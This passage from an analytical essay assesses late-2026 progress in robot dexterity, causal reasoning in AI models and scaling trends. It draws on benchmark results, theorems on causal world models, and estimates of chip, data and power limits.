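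Grippers generally did better, but on different tasks, so the table doesn't prove that they are better tools. The 89.6% success rate at insertion is hard to interpret without knowing how tight the fit was. Still, the results support Brooks's view that simpler machines will be useful sooner than humanoid hands. Whole-body tasks were unreliable too. With a different pair of hands, Apollo picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, but from the floor only 45.7%.

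DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, moving liquid with a pipette and tying a bow on a gift box. DeepMind found that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task, and movements were 20% to 30% faster. If the gains in success rate are relative, a task with a 36% success rate would rise to between 47% and 72%. Gains that large can't apply to every task, since a 92% success rate can't rise by 30%.

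The more important test took place outside the laboratory, on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each car required. DeepMind reports that they succeeded 96% of the time. This was a pilot, and moving brackets is a much narrower job than housework.

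The claim of "human-level dexterity" on the product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* is premature. In July Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, had described this as something her team was still working towards. Tying a bow in a demonstration is impressive because ribbon bends unpredictably, but it doesn't show how often the robot can do it. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Parada says that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on specific jobs and the ability to do many. Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulation.

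### One model for many tasks

Physical Intelligence had to fine-tune its model separately for each task in Holson's challenge. Its next general model, π0.7, largely removed that step. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence reported that π0.7 could make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry about as reliably as specialist models, each trained on one of those jobs through reinforcement learning. It completed more boxes and more of the hardest laundry per hour than the specialists. It also roughly matched specialists at three tasks like Holson's: making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out and driving through a door.

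This weakens the idea that robots must give up reliability to become general, but only somewhat, because π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of the specialist models at work. When the researchers left out all recordings of earlier models' attempts, π0.7 did worse at every job they checked, especially in speed. So one model can do several jobs well, but specialist models had to develop much of that skill first.

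The company compared π0.7's laundry folding on industrial arms with that of ten of its most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice. The operators, folding a shirt with those arms by remote control for the first time, averaged 90.9% task progress. π0.7, which was equally new to the job on those arms, roughly matched them. Operators had usually approached the cloth at an angle on the smaller robot, but the model gripped it from straight above on the larger one, so it wasn't merely replaying recorded movements.

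### Adding touch

Researchers have also started to collect touch data on a larger scale. Robbyant, a robotics company owned by China's Ant Group, released the LingBot-Touch model in November 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026) reports that Robbyant trained it on nearly 5,000 hours of touch recordings from gloves that people wore and robot hands that people controlled remotely.

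Touch sensors are hard to combine because different types produce incompatible signals. LingBot-Touch handles three types: magnetic sensors, sensors that film a soft surface as it deforms, and sensors whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. A separate input stage for each type converts its signals into tokens for a shared network. The model maps every point of contact onto shared fingertip coordinates. It learns by predicting an abstract summary of the touch signal from the signal at nearby points on the finger and nearby moments. Its output can go to whichever model controls the robot.

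Robbyant tested it on 26 real tasks, including turning pages and identifying mahjong tiles. Across four different control models, adding LingBot-Touch raised average success rates by 14 to 26 percentage points. When one of them unscrewed a bottle cap, the results were:

- 56.25% with no touch data
- 62.5% with the raw touch signals
- 90% with LingBot-Touch

These figures support both sides of the argument about touch. Brooks was right that touch contains information cameras miss, and that engineers have to work out how to present it to a learning system, since the raw signals helped very little. But the solution was itself a learned model, and more data appears to help, since the larger version was still improving as its training data approached 5,000 hours, about a hundredth of the amount Generalist used for GEN-1.

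The test on a second robot hand is the most relevant to Brooks's point that nobody has an established way to record touch and replay it elsewhere. That hand used a model of magnetic sensor that was not in LingBot-Touch's training data. LingBot-Touch had learned about magnetic touch only from gloves worn by people, yet it worked with the new sensor without further training, although the control model needed demonstrations with the new hand. If other teams can repeat this with other hands, companies could collect touch data from workers as cheaply as they now collect video. All the results so far come from Robbyant's own laboratory tests.

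### What 96% means on a production line

Suppose that the 96% at Mercedes-Benz is the success rate for each bracket, and that failures are independent. The chance of moving 50 brackets in a row correctly is then

P = 0.96^50 ≈ 13%

With a 99.9% success rate per bracket, it would be about 95%. The robot would have to cut its failure rate fortyfold, from 4% to 0.1%. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, told reporters that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult.

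Improving reliability through demonstrations alone could take a very large number of them. Given the exponents Xu and colleagues measured for their simulated peg, cutting failures fortyfold would take about 170 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm of clearance, and about 270 million times as many at 4 mm. Reinforcement learning may need less data for tasks with tight clearances. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that made its robots more productive at precise tasks with only a few hours of practice data.

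It may also be easier to fix failures than to prevent them. If the robot notices every failure and can retry once with the same 96% chance of success, it fails on 0.16% of brackets, and its chance of completing all 50 rises from 13% to 92%. If it notices only half of its failures, that chance is 35%, so noticing a mistake matters as much as being able to correct it.

In *Beyond Spectacle*, Roberts calls error recovery the hardest part of a complex task. At the Beijing games, robots had trouble when a cable lay at the wrong angle or a package shifted unexpectedly. A second attempt is also useful only if the first did no damage, which is likely for a misplaced bracket but not for a dropped egg. The arithmetic may also overstate Apollo's reliability, because DeepMind says the robot already corrected some problems by itself, so the 96% could be the success rate after recovery.

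A faster robot has more time for second attempts, so speed can partly make up for unreliability. Physical Intelligence often measures successes per hour for this reason. A robot that makes 100 attempts an hour and succeeds at 90% of them completes 90 items, while a more careful one that makes 80 attempts at 99% completes about 79. The faster robot is the better choice if failures cause little damage or delay, but not if each one stops the line.

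A slow robot can also work longer hours. At a third of a person's speed, a robot that never stops does as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift. At a tenth of a person's speed, the slowest that Holson's rules allowed, it does 2.4 hours' worth. Gemini Robotics 2.5 adds a further delay because it runs on cloud servers, so the robot has to wait for commands to arrive.

### Robots with paying customers

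Companies that sell robots' work today mostly handle the remaining failures by having people step in remotely. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its models. One of them, Ultra, earns revenue from robots that pack online orders in American warehouses. In one continuous video of a full shift, a robot worked at 96.4% autonomy, and a remote team intervened when it got stuck.

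If autonomy here means the share of time without human control, people controlled that robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after at most 27 robots, and fewer in practice, because several would sometimes need help at once. So a robot that can stop safely and wait for help can replace a lot of labour without being nearly perfect. The customer's savings also depend on how quickly the robot packs compared with a person.

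Weave's robots fold clothes for a laundromat in San Francisco, and remote specialists help when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the model's pretraining, runs of missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions per load fell by half. Ultra also uses its interventions as training data. This approach is close to Goldberg's plan for robots whose earnings pay for their training data, and seems to be working for narrow jobs.

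Laundromats and packing stations are much easier for robots than homes, because the robot stays in one place and a company can set it up for one kind of work. Holson told Scientific American that a robot that performs well in a demonstration might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, which can turn days of collection into months.

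Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15 before these results. His new estimate is a little more cautious than Levine's.

Safety is another reason for companies to start outside the home. Chris Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature Portfolio that heavy humanoids are dangerous without supervision because they could easily hurt someone if they fell. A humanoid needs a lot of energy to stay upright, and it falls over if it loses power. Holson prefers a robot with arms on a wheeled base, which couldn't easily climb stairs but can stop without falling over.

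## Do models trained on recorded data learn causes?

Causal modelling is the other bottleneck sceptics mention most often. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be learned about causes from observations alone, but recorded data also include the results of experiments. Controlled studies show that a model can learn from such records how to investigate causes, but also that a model can predict very well without learning the causes behind its data. The best language models tested by October 2026 could find many hidden causes by experiment, though they nearly always failed when a problem had two separate causes.

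### Why a robust agent must know causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They describe the environment as a causal graph with a finite number of variables, including every common cause. The agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a score. The proof rests on these assumptions:

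- The decision affects the score but not the rest of the environment. A weather forecast meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but steering a car does not.
- No single way of deciding is best under all conditions. Otherwise the agent could ignore its environment.
- The agent faces a very large set of changes. Someone might fix any variable at a chosen value, shift it, add noise to it or hide it from the agent, or pick between such changes at random. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain.
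- The agent's regret, which is how far its average score falls short of the best possible one, stays small after every change.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only for finely tuned cases that have zero probability.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. It rains on 30% of days, but on 80% of days when the barometer reads low. A researcher who can see only the forecasts wants to know whether the forecaster understands what the barometer does. She says that with probability q, someone has pushed the needle down and left the weather alone. Otherwise, someone has pushed the needle down and also, by some miracle, made it rain. If p is the chance of rain after someone pushes the needle down, then

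P(rain) = q·p + (1 − q)

The best forecast switches from rain to dry when this probability falls to ½, which happens at q = 1/(2(1 − p)). If the forecaster switches at q = 0.71, the researcher can work out that p is 0.3. If she gets the same value of p for pushing the needle up, the needle has no effect on rain.

A forecaster who mistook the correlation for causation would expect an 80% chance of rain after someone pushed the needle down, and so would forecast rain at every value of q. At q = 1, it would be right 30% of the time when 70% was possible. So the forecaster can keep its regret low only if it knows whether moving the needle affects the chance of rain.

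The full proof repeats this for every variable that matters to the score, and recovers the whole causal graph with its probabilities. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and the model may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes, even for a different scoring rule.

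Both sides of the debate can use this result. It supports Pearl's view that very capable AI needs causal models. For example, a medical AI working on a new ward, where patients have already had a treatment that changes their symptoms, must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. But the result also means that if training produces a system that copes with enough such changes, the system has learned a causal model, whatever its architecture. Rewarding a system for performing well across these changes therefore also rewards it for learning causes.

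The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Richens and Everitt warn that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. They also had to assume a much wider range of changes than any real system faces, though they expect that coping with fewer changes still requires some causal knowledge. Their first assumption excludes most robotics, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

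### Agents that pursue long goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model because the world can serve as its own model.

Here the environment has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules and is fully visible to the agent. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, sometimes with alternatives. A maintenance robot's goal, for instance, might be either to carry out a sequence of repairs or to find an engineer. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error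 of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. With 500 steps, its model's error is at most 0.045.

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two goals. For example, a researcher could ask the agent to press a button 100 times and to commit in advance to making a light come on either at most 60 times or more than 60 times. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and repeating the question with other thresholds narrows down the probability.

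Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimized only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of this kind. Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a heater at the same moment. An agent can use the switch for any goal without having learned whether the lamp's circuit drives the heater or the reverse. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the agent needs that knowledge to predict whether the switch will still turn on the heater.

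In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered an accurate model from an agent that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require a near-perfect agent. However, it assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which robots rarely do, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues also conclude that training a truly general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

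### Learning to experiment from recordings

These theorems establish what a capable agent must know, but not whether it can learn this from recorded data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), in effect asking whether someone could learn to be a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments.

The simplest system had five variables, A to E, and a causal graph that changed from trial to trial. An expert program set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner only imitated recordings of this expert, and in all of them D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

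The researchers then let the learner act for itself in systems where D strongly affected E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner soon experimented on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

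This is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' finding that an imitator can mistake its own actions for evidence. In their example, the expert already knew which box held the prize, and the recording left this out. Lampinen's expert started out ignorant and learned everything through recorded experiments, so an imitator could learn the same things in the same way. Scientific papers and records of programmers fixing bugs are often closer to Lampinen's case, although experts also leave out a lot of what they know.

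Written explanations helped as well. In another task, the object that earned a reward was unusual in colour, shape and texture, so learners couldn't tell from the recordings which feature mattered. Learners that were also trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the features no longer coincided. The researchers then tried a similar task on Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could find the relevant feature by experiment even when that feature had never mattered in the examples, but only if the prompt included explanations or reasoning.

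Pearl argued that a system trained on recorded data stays at the level of association whatever its objective. Lampinen and colleagues reply that reading about an experiment doesn't reduce its results to mere observations. Their study is a clear counterexample to the claim that passive training can't teach a system to investigate causes. It is weaker evidence about how such a system would do in a laboratory, because the causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the learner had a ready-made action for every variable. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn by acting to do better.

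### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model that sees no experiments may learn much less about causes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

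Kepler could also predict orbits well, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to predict forces, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions were poor.

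They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and didn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

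Researchers found a similar result with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It seems to have learned about as much of the board as its original task required. This fits the theory well, because predicting undisturbed orbits doesn't require a model to know what would happen if someone changed a planet's mass.

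*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. After 20 billion tokens of training, it had only partly learned this, and its internal representation of a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A model that can't measure distance reliably is unlikely to find a force that depends on distance.

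More data would have been an expensive remedy. In small experiments on simple waves, the error in the model's map of positions followed the formula

error ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times the data would remove 93% of the error. But when Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the gains from extra data slowed markedly. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more.

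Their full solution involved three changes. They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how far back it could look. With a long history, the model behaved like Kepler and fitted an ellipse through the past positions. When it could see only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force. The reason is that, over a short time step,

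next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

With so little history, the model has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines.

A simple change in design solved a problem that more data had barely reduced, which is encouraging for people who think ordinary engineering will be enough. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law, so they could recognise the right design when they found it. For an unknown system, a model that uses the last two steps and one that uses the last hundred might predict the recordings equally well, and researchers would have to disturb the system to find out which was right.

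### Recall and calculation

Tests of causal reasoning in language models can measure very different abilities. A model can answer some questions by recalling a causal fact, such as that smoking causes cancer, as the causal parrots thesis describes. Other tests require it to calculate an answer from a causal graph or a story. New science depends on a third ability, finding unknown causes by experiment, which is harder to test.

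Two tests by Jin and colleagues from 2023 shaped early opinion. CLadder had about 10,000 questions that a model could answer by calculating from a known causal graph. In Corr2Cause, the model had to judge whether a causal claim followed from a list of which variables were correlated. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on Corr2Cause, and that 17 language models did little better than guessing. Further training raised one small model's score to 92, but models trained this way did badly when the variables were renamed. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

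In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. A passage about a heart patient, for example, might come with questions about what caused the poor blood flow, what will happen if doctors reopen the artery, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. The researchers removed cases in which leading models recognised the causal link without the passage, so recall should have helped little. The scores below are for prompts that included a few worked examples.

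| | Cause stated in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 84.7% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 83.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0% | 59.8% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.8% | 28.6% | 23.8% |

Guessing would score 20%. The best models nearly matched people at finding a cause in the text, which is mainly reading comprehension, but fell well behind on counterfactuals. Among the Qwen models, going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters hardly changed the score for finding a cause, but raised scores on the other two, harder kinds of question by 14 and 18 points. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap with people may be smaller now.

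Some of the gap may also come from the scoring. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes on counterfactuals were answers the passage didn't support. The test penalizes relying on outside knowledge, which doctors and scientists routinely do in their work.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models design causal studies. For each of 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms, models were given only the background and the aim, and had to choose a statistical method, the variables and the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion. GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall score of 0.578 out of 1, but it chose the right type of statistical model only 49.3% of the time. Dividing the work among several agents, including a theorist and a critic, raised scores by up to 25.1%.

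This is closer to real research, but the test measures agreement with the published design, and economists often disagree about which design is best. GPT-5.1 has also had several successors.

### Imagined interventions

Roy and Parbhoo report that language models do better at causal discovery when they can intervene, though the interventions are hypothetical questions rather than experiments. A language model proposes several causal graphs, then answers questions such as whether C would change if someone set the value of A. A separate program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answers. They tested the method with six language models, including GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5-122B and Llama 3.3 70B. It matched specially trained models on the Corr2Cause test and beat them by an average of 24% on a new test with up to 24 variables.

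The new test is weak evidence because the correct answer to all 18,000 questions is no, so a program that always answered no would get a perfect score. The comparison models were also versions of RoBERTa-Large, a small model with 355 million parameters.

A more basic problem is that asking a model about an intervention doesn't produce new information about the world. If A causes B and B causes C, the three variables can have the same correlations as they would if B caused both A and C. Setting A would change C only in the first case, and we can't tell from the correlations which case is real.

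Roy and Parbhoo's proof that their method works quickly can't be right as stated, either. By their formula, four rounds give at least a 90% chance of finding the right graph among 1,000 candidates when answers are correct 90% of the time. But four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible combinations, too few to single out one graph in 1,000. That would take about ten answers, even if all of them were correct.

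They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning can't reliably separate graphs with very similar correlations. The proof assumes that training barely changes the model's internal representations, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so the result is not a general limit on current methods.

### Finding hidden causes by experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test in which language models have to run experiments. Each model takes charge of a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The system has about 25 controls and 26 signals to measure. The researchers assign each control's causal role at random, so facts about real greenhouses are of little use.

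The model can run 15 experiments, each on 400 units, and analyse the results with code. It then recommends a fix and explains what went wrong. The fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix. GPT-6 Astra gave both a working fix and a correct explanation in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights scored below 4%.

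The share of systems that the three leading models fixed, with or without a correct explanation, depended heavily on the causal structure. These are some of the nine structures in the test:

| Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control changes the reading but not the real output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
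| The best dose is in the middle of the range | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| There are two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

These results are hard to explain as recall. A model that relied only on correlations would do badly when they point the wrong way, yet GPT-6 Astra fixed more than half of the systems where they did. The failures suggest difficulty completing an investigation. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of cases, but tried a complete working fix in only about half. The missing piece was usually a second control or the right dose.

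Some of the models' errors seem to have come from limited memory, which reflects the set-up more than their grasp of causes. At each turn, they were given only their latest result and their own notes, although they could use code to look at earlier data. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its share of fully correct answers rose from 41% to 56%.

GPT-6 Astra fixed 53% of the systems, only slightly more than the 51% fixed by a short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested them in that order. The program was poor at explaining the cause and, like GPT-6 Astra, failed when there were two causes. But its score shows that a model can fix many of these systems without sophisticated causal reasoning, as long as it runs some experiments.

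Models did much better in a companion test that specified which causal question to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of the harder questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a system, got 90%. So current models are often good at using causal evidence once they are given the question, but much less reliable at deciding what to investigate. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November 2026, too late for this test.

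### What would settle it

A decisive test would use causes that no text describes, as ACED does, and give people, language models and simple programs the same number of experiments. Examiners would then change the system in many ways, tell the participants what had changed and score their new decisions. A single successful fix can be luck, but good decisions after a wide range of changes would be much stronger evidence of a causal model, for the reason given by Richens and Everitt's theorem.

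The test should also compare a model that has learned only from recordings with a copy that has also had reinforcement learning on other hidden systems. If only the copy succeeded, current methods would be enough for the task, but learning from recordings alone would not. Testing models of several sizes would show whether the failure rate keeps falling as models grow or levels off. If it levelled off far above the rate for trained scientists, both with and without reinforcement learning, sceptics would have strong evidence that current methods are missing something.

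Ideally, part of the test would take place in a real laboratory. For example, biologists could engineer cells with an artificial gene circuit, so that only the examiners would know the right answer. Participants would have to deal with delays and measurement errors, which ACED leaves out. A cheaper first step would be to have trained scientists attempt ACED's simulated systems. Chen and colleagues report no human scores, so nobody can yet tell whether a competent person would score higher than 43%.

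## Are the returns to scale falling?

Under a power law, each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the one before. Yet AI has improved faster since 2024 than in the two years before. Both can be true, because developers keep multiplying their computing power and finding ways to use it more efficiently.

### How falling returns can still give steady progress

Suppose a model's score on some test rises by 10 points whenever its developer multiplies the computing power by ten:

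S = 10 · log₁₀(C · M)

Here S is the score, C is the computing power, and M is how efficiently the training method uses it. C and M both start at 1. If M stays at 1, raising the score from 0 to 10 takes 9 extra units of computing power, going from 10 to 20 takes another 90, and going from 20 to 30 takes another 900, so the average gain per extra unit falls tenfold from each stage to the next.

But if C grows fivefold every year, the score rises by 7 points every year, even though each point takes more computing power than the last. If better methods also triple M each year, so that a given score takes a third as much computing power as the year before, the score rises by nearly 12 points a year.

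| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in efficiency | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | None | 7.0 |
| Fivefold | Threefold | 11.8 |
| 2.5-fold | Threefold | 8.8 |
| None | Threefold | 4.8 |

A shortage of chips would therefore slow progress without ending it. The score stops rising only if computing power and methods both stop improving.

Customers see the same pattern in prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running one set of ten tests on Fable 5, released in June 2026, cost $9,940, twice as much as for Anthropic's previous model, for a score only 5.7% higher. Five months later Anthropic was selling a better model, Fable 5.2, for 20% less per token, going by the prices in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A job's total cost also depends on how many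 tokens the model uses. Still, returns looked poor in a comparison of the models available in June, but much better by November.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The broadest measure of progress comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

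Epoch fitted the faster trend to 13 record-setting models, the last from June 2026. Extended to mid-November, the trend gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174 for the next record. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the record then was 174, at the very top of the interval. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that another company's model, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon matched it, so the result was probably not a fluke. But two models are too few to establish that the trend has steepened again.

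The cause of the 2024 speed-up is less clear. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April of that year, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Such dates are imprecise, but changes other than reasoning models may have contributed.

An index point also has no natural meaning. A straight line shows steady progress on Epoch's scale, but the line might curve if the tests were combined in another reasonable way. Models take these tests on a computer, so a model could gain 50 points without getting any better at guiding a robot's hand to screw in a light bulb.

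### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long an AI can work on its own. It also says the human times are probably too long, because the people tested knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

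For any success rate p, the horizon is

H(p) = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 16 hours and β is 1. The 80% horizon is then 4 hours, and the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. A model can therefore have an impressive 50% horizon and still be unsuitable for long jobs that must nearly always succeed. The estimates are also sensitive to the fitting method. Until March 2026, METR had by mistake used a version of the fit with an extra penalty term.

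In its January 2026 update, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. Over the whole period it studied, the doubling time was 196.5 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year. METR also said it had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. That makes the horizons of later models very uncertain, since a test can't measure ability above its hardest tasks. The tasks are mostly software work, and none involves handling physical objects.

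### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Scores on FrontierMath, the mathematics test, are also close to the maximum, with models reaching 94% by September 2026. On the hardest tier, a leading model scored below 10% in early 2026 and Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on that tier. The problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so the test doesn't measure physical skills or the ability to choose which questions are worth asking. Scores will barely rise from now on, but that won't be evidence about whether the returns to scale are falling.

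Chollet's ARC puzzles were supposed to be harder to master through more training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the third version, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them. These are the best-known results under the standard test conditions:

| Model | Released or tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
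| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% |

The first score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the last two are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

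Part of this rapid rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Each action is a piece of experience, so this result bears directly on Sutskever's complaint that models learn too little from each example. It is good evidence that a trained model can learn a new game efficiently, but not that its original training was efficient.

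The games also have fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ACED's simulated production systems, where correlations can be misleading. A real workshop also has friction, wear and objects that slip.

One recent result suggests that general models may become better at robot control as a side effect of other improvements. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, Hindustan Times reports. It beat most systems built specifically to control robots. But simulators are least accurate when surfaces touch, so the result is better evidence about planning movements than about fastening a button.

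### Chips, text, electricity and money

In the example above, steady progress depends on computing power that keeps multiplying. Globaia puts this growth at fivefold a year, close to older estimates for the largest training runs. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. A developer's biggest training run can grow faster than the chip supply if it uses a rising share of the chips, but only until that share approaches 100%.

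Growth in chip sales slowed in the same years that Epoch's capabilities index began to rise faster. Chips take time to install and use, so capabilities needn't closely track sales. But the comparison suggests that better methods, or better uses of the same chips, have accounted for a growing share of recent progress.

Text may be the first input to run short. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion. If the largest training sets have tripled every year since then, they will reach 300 trillion in early 2027. This is a soft limit, because developers can reuse text several times before the benefit drops much, and can generate more in fields where a computer can check the answers.

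Electricity is a harder limit. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Power was the tightest constraint it considered, followed by the supply of chips. If training runs grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would reach that size around the end of 2028, before Epoch AI expects enough power to be available.

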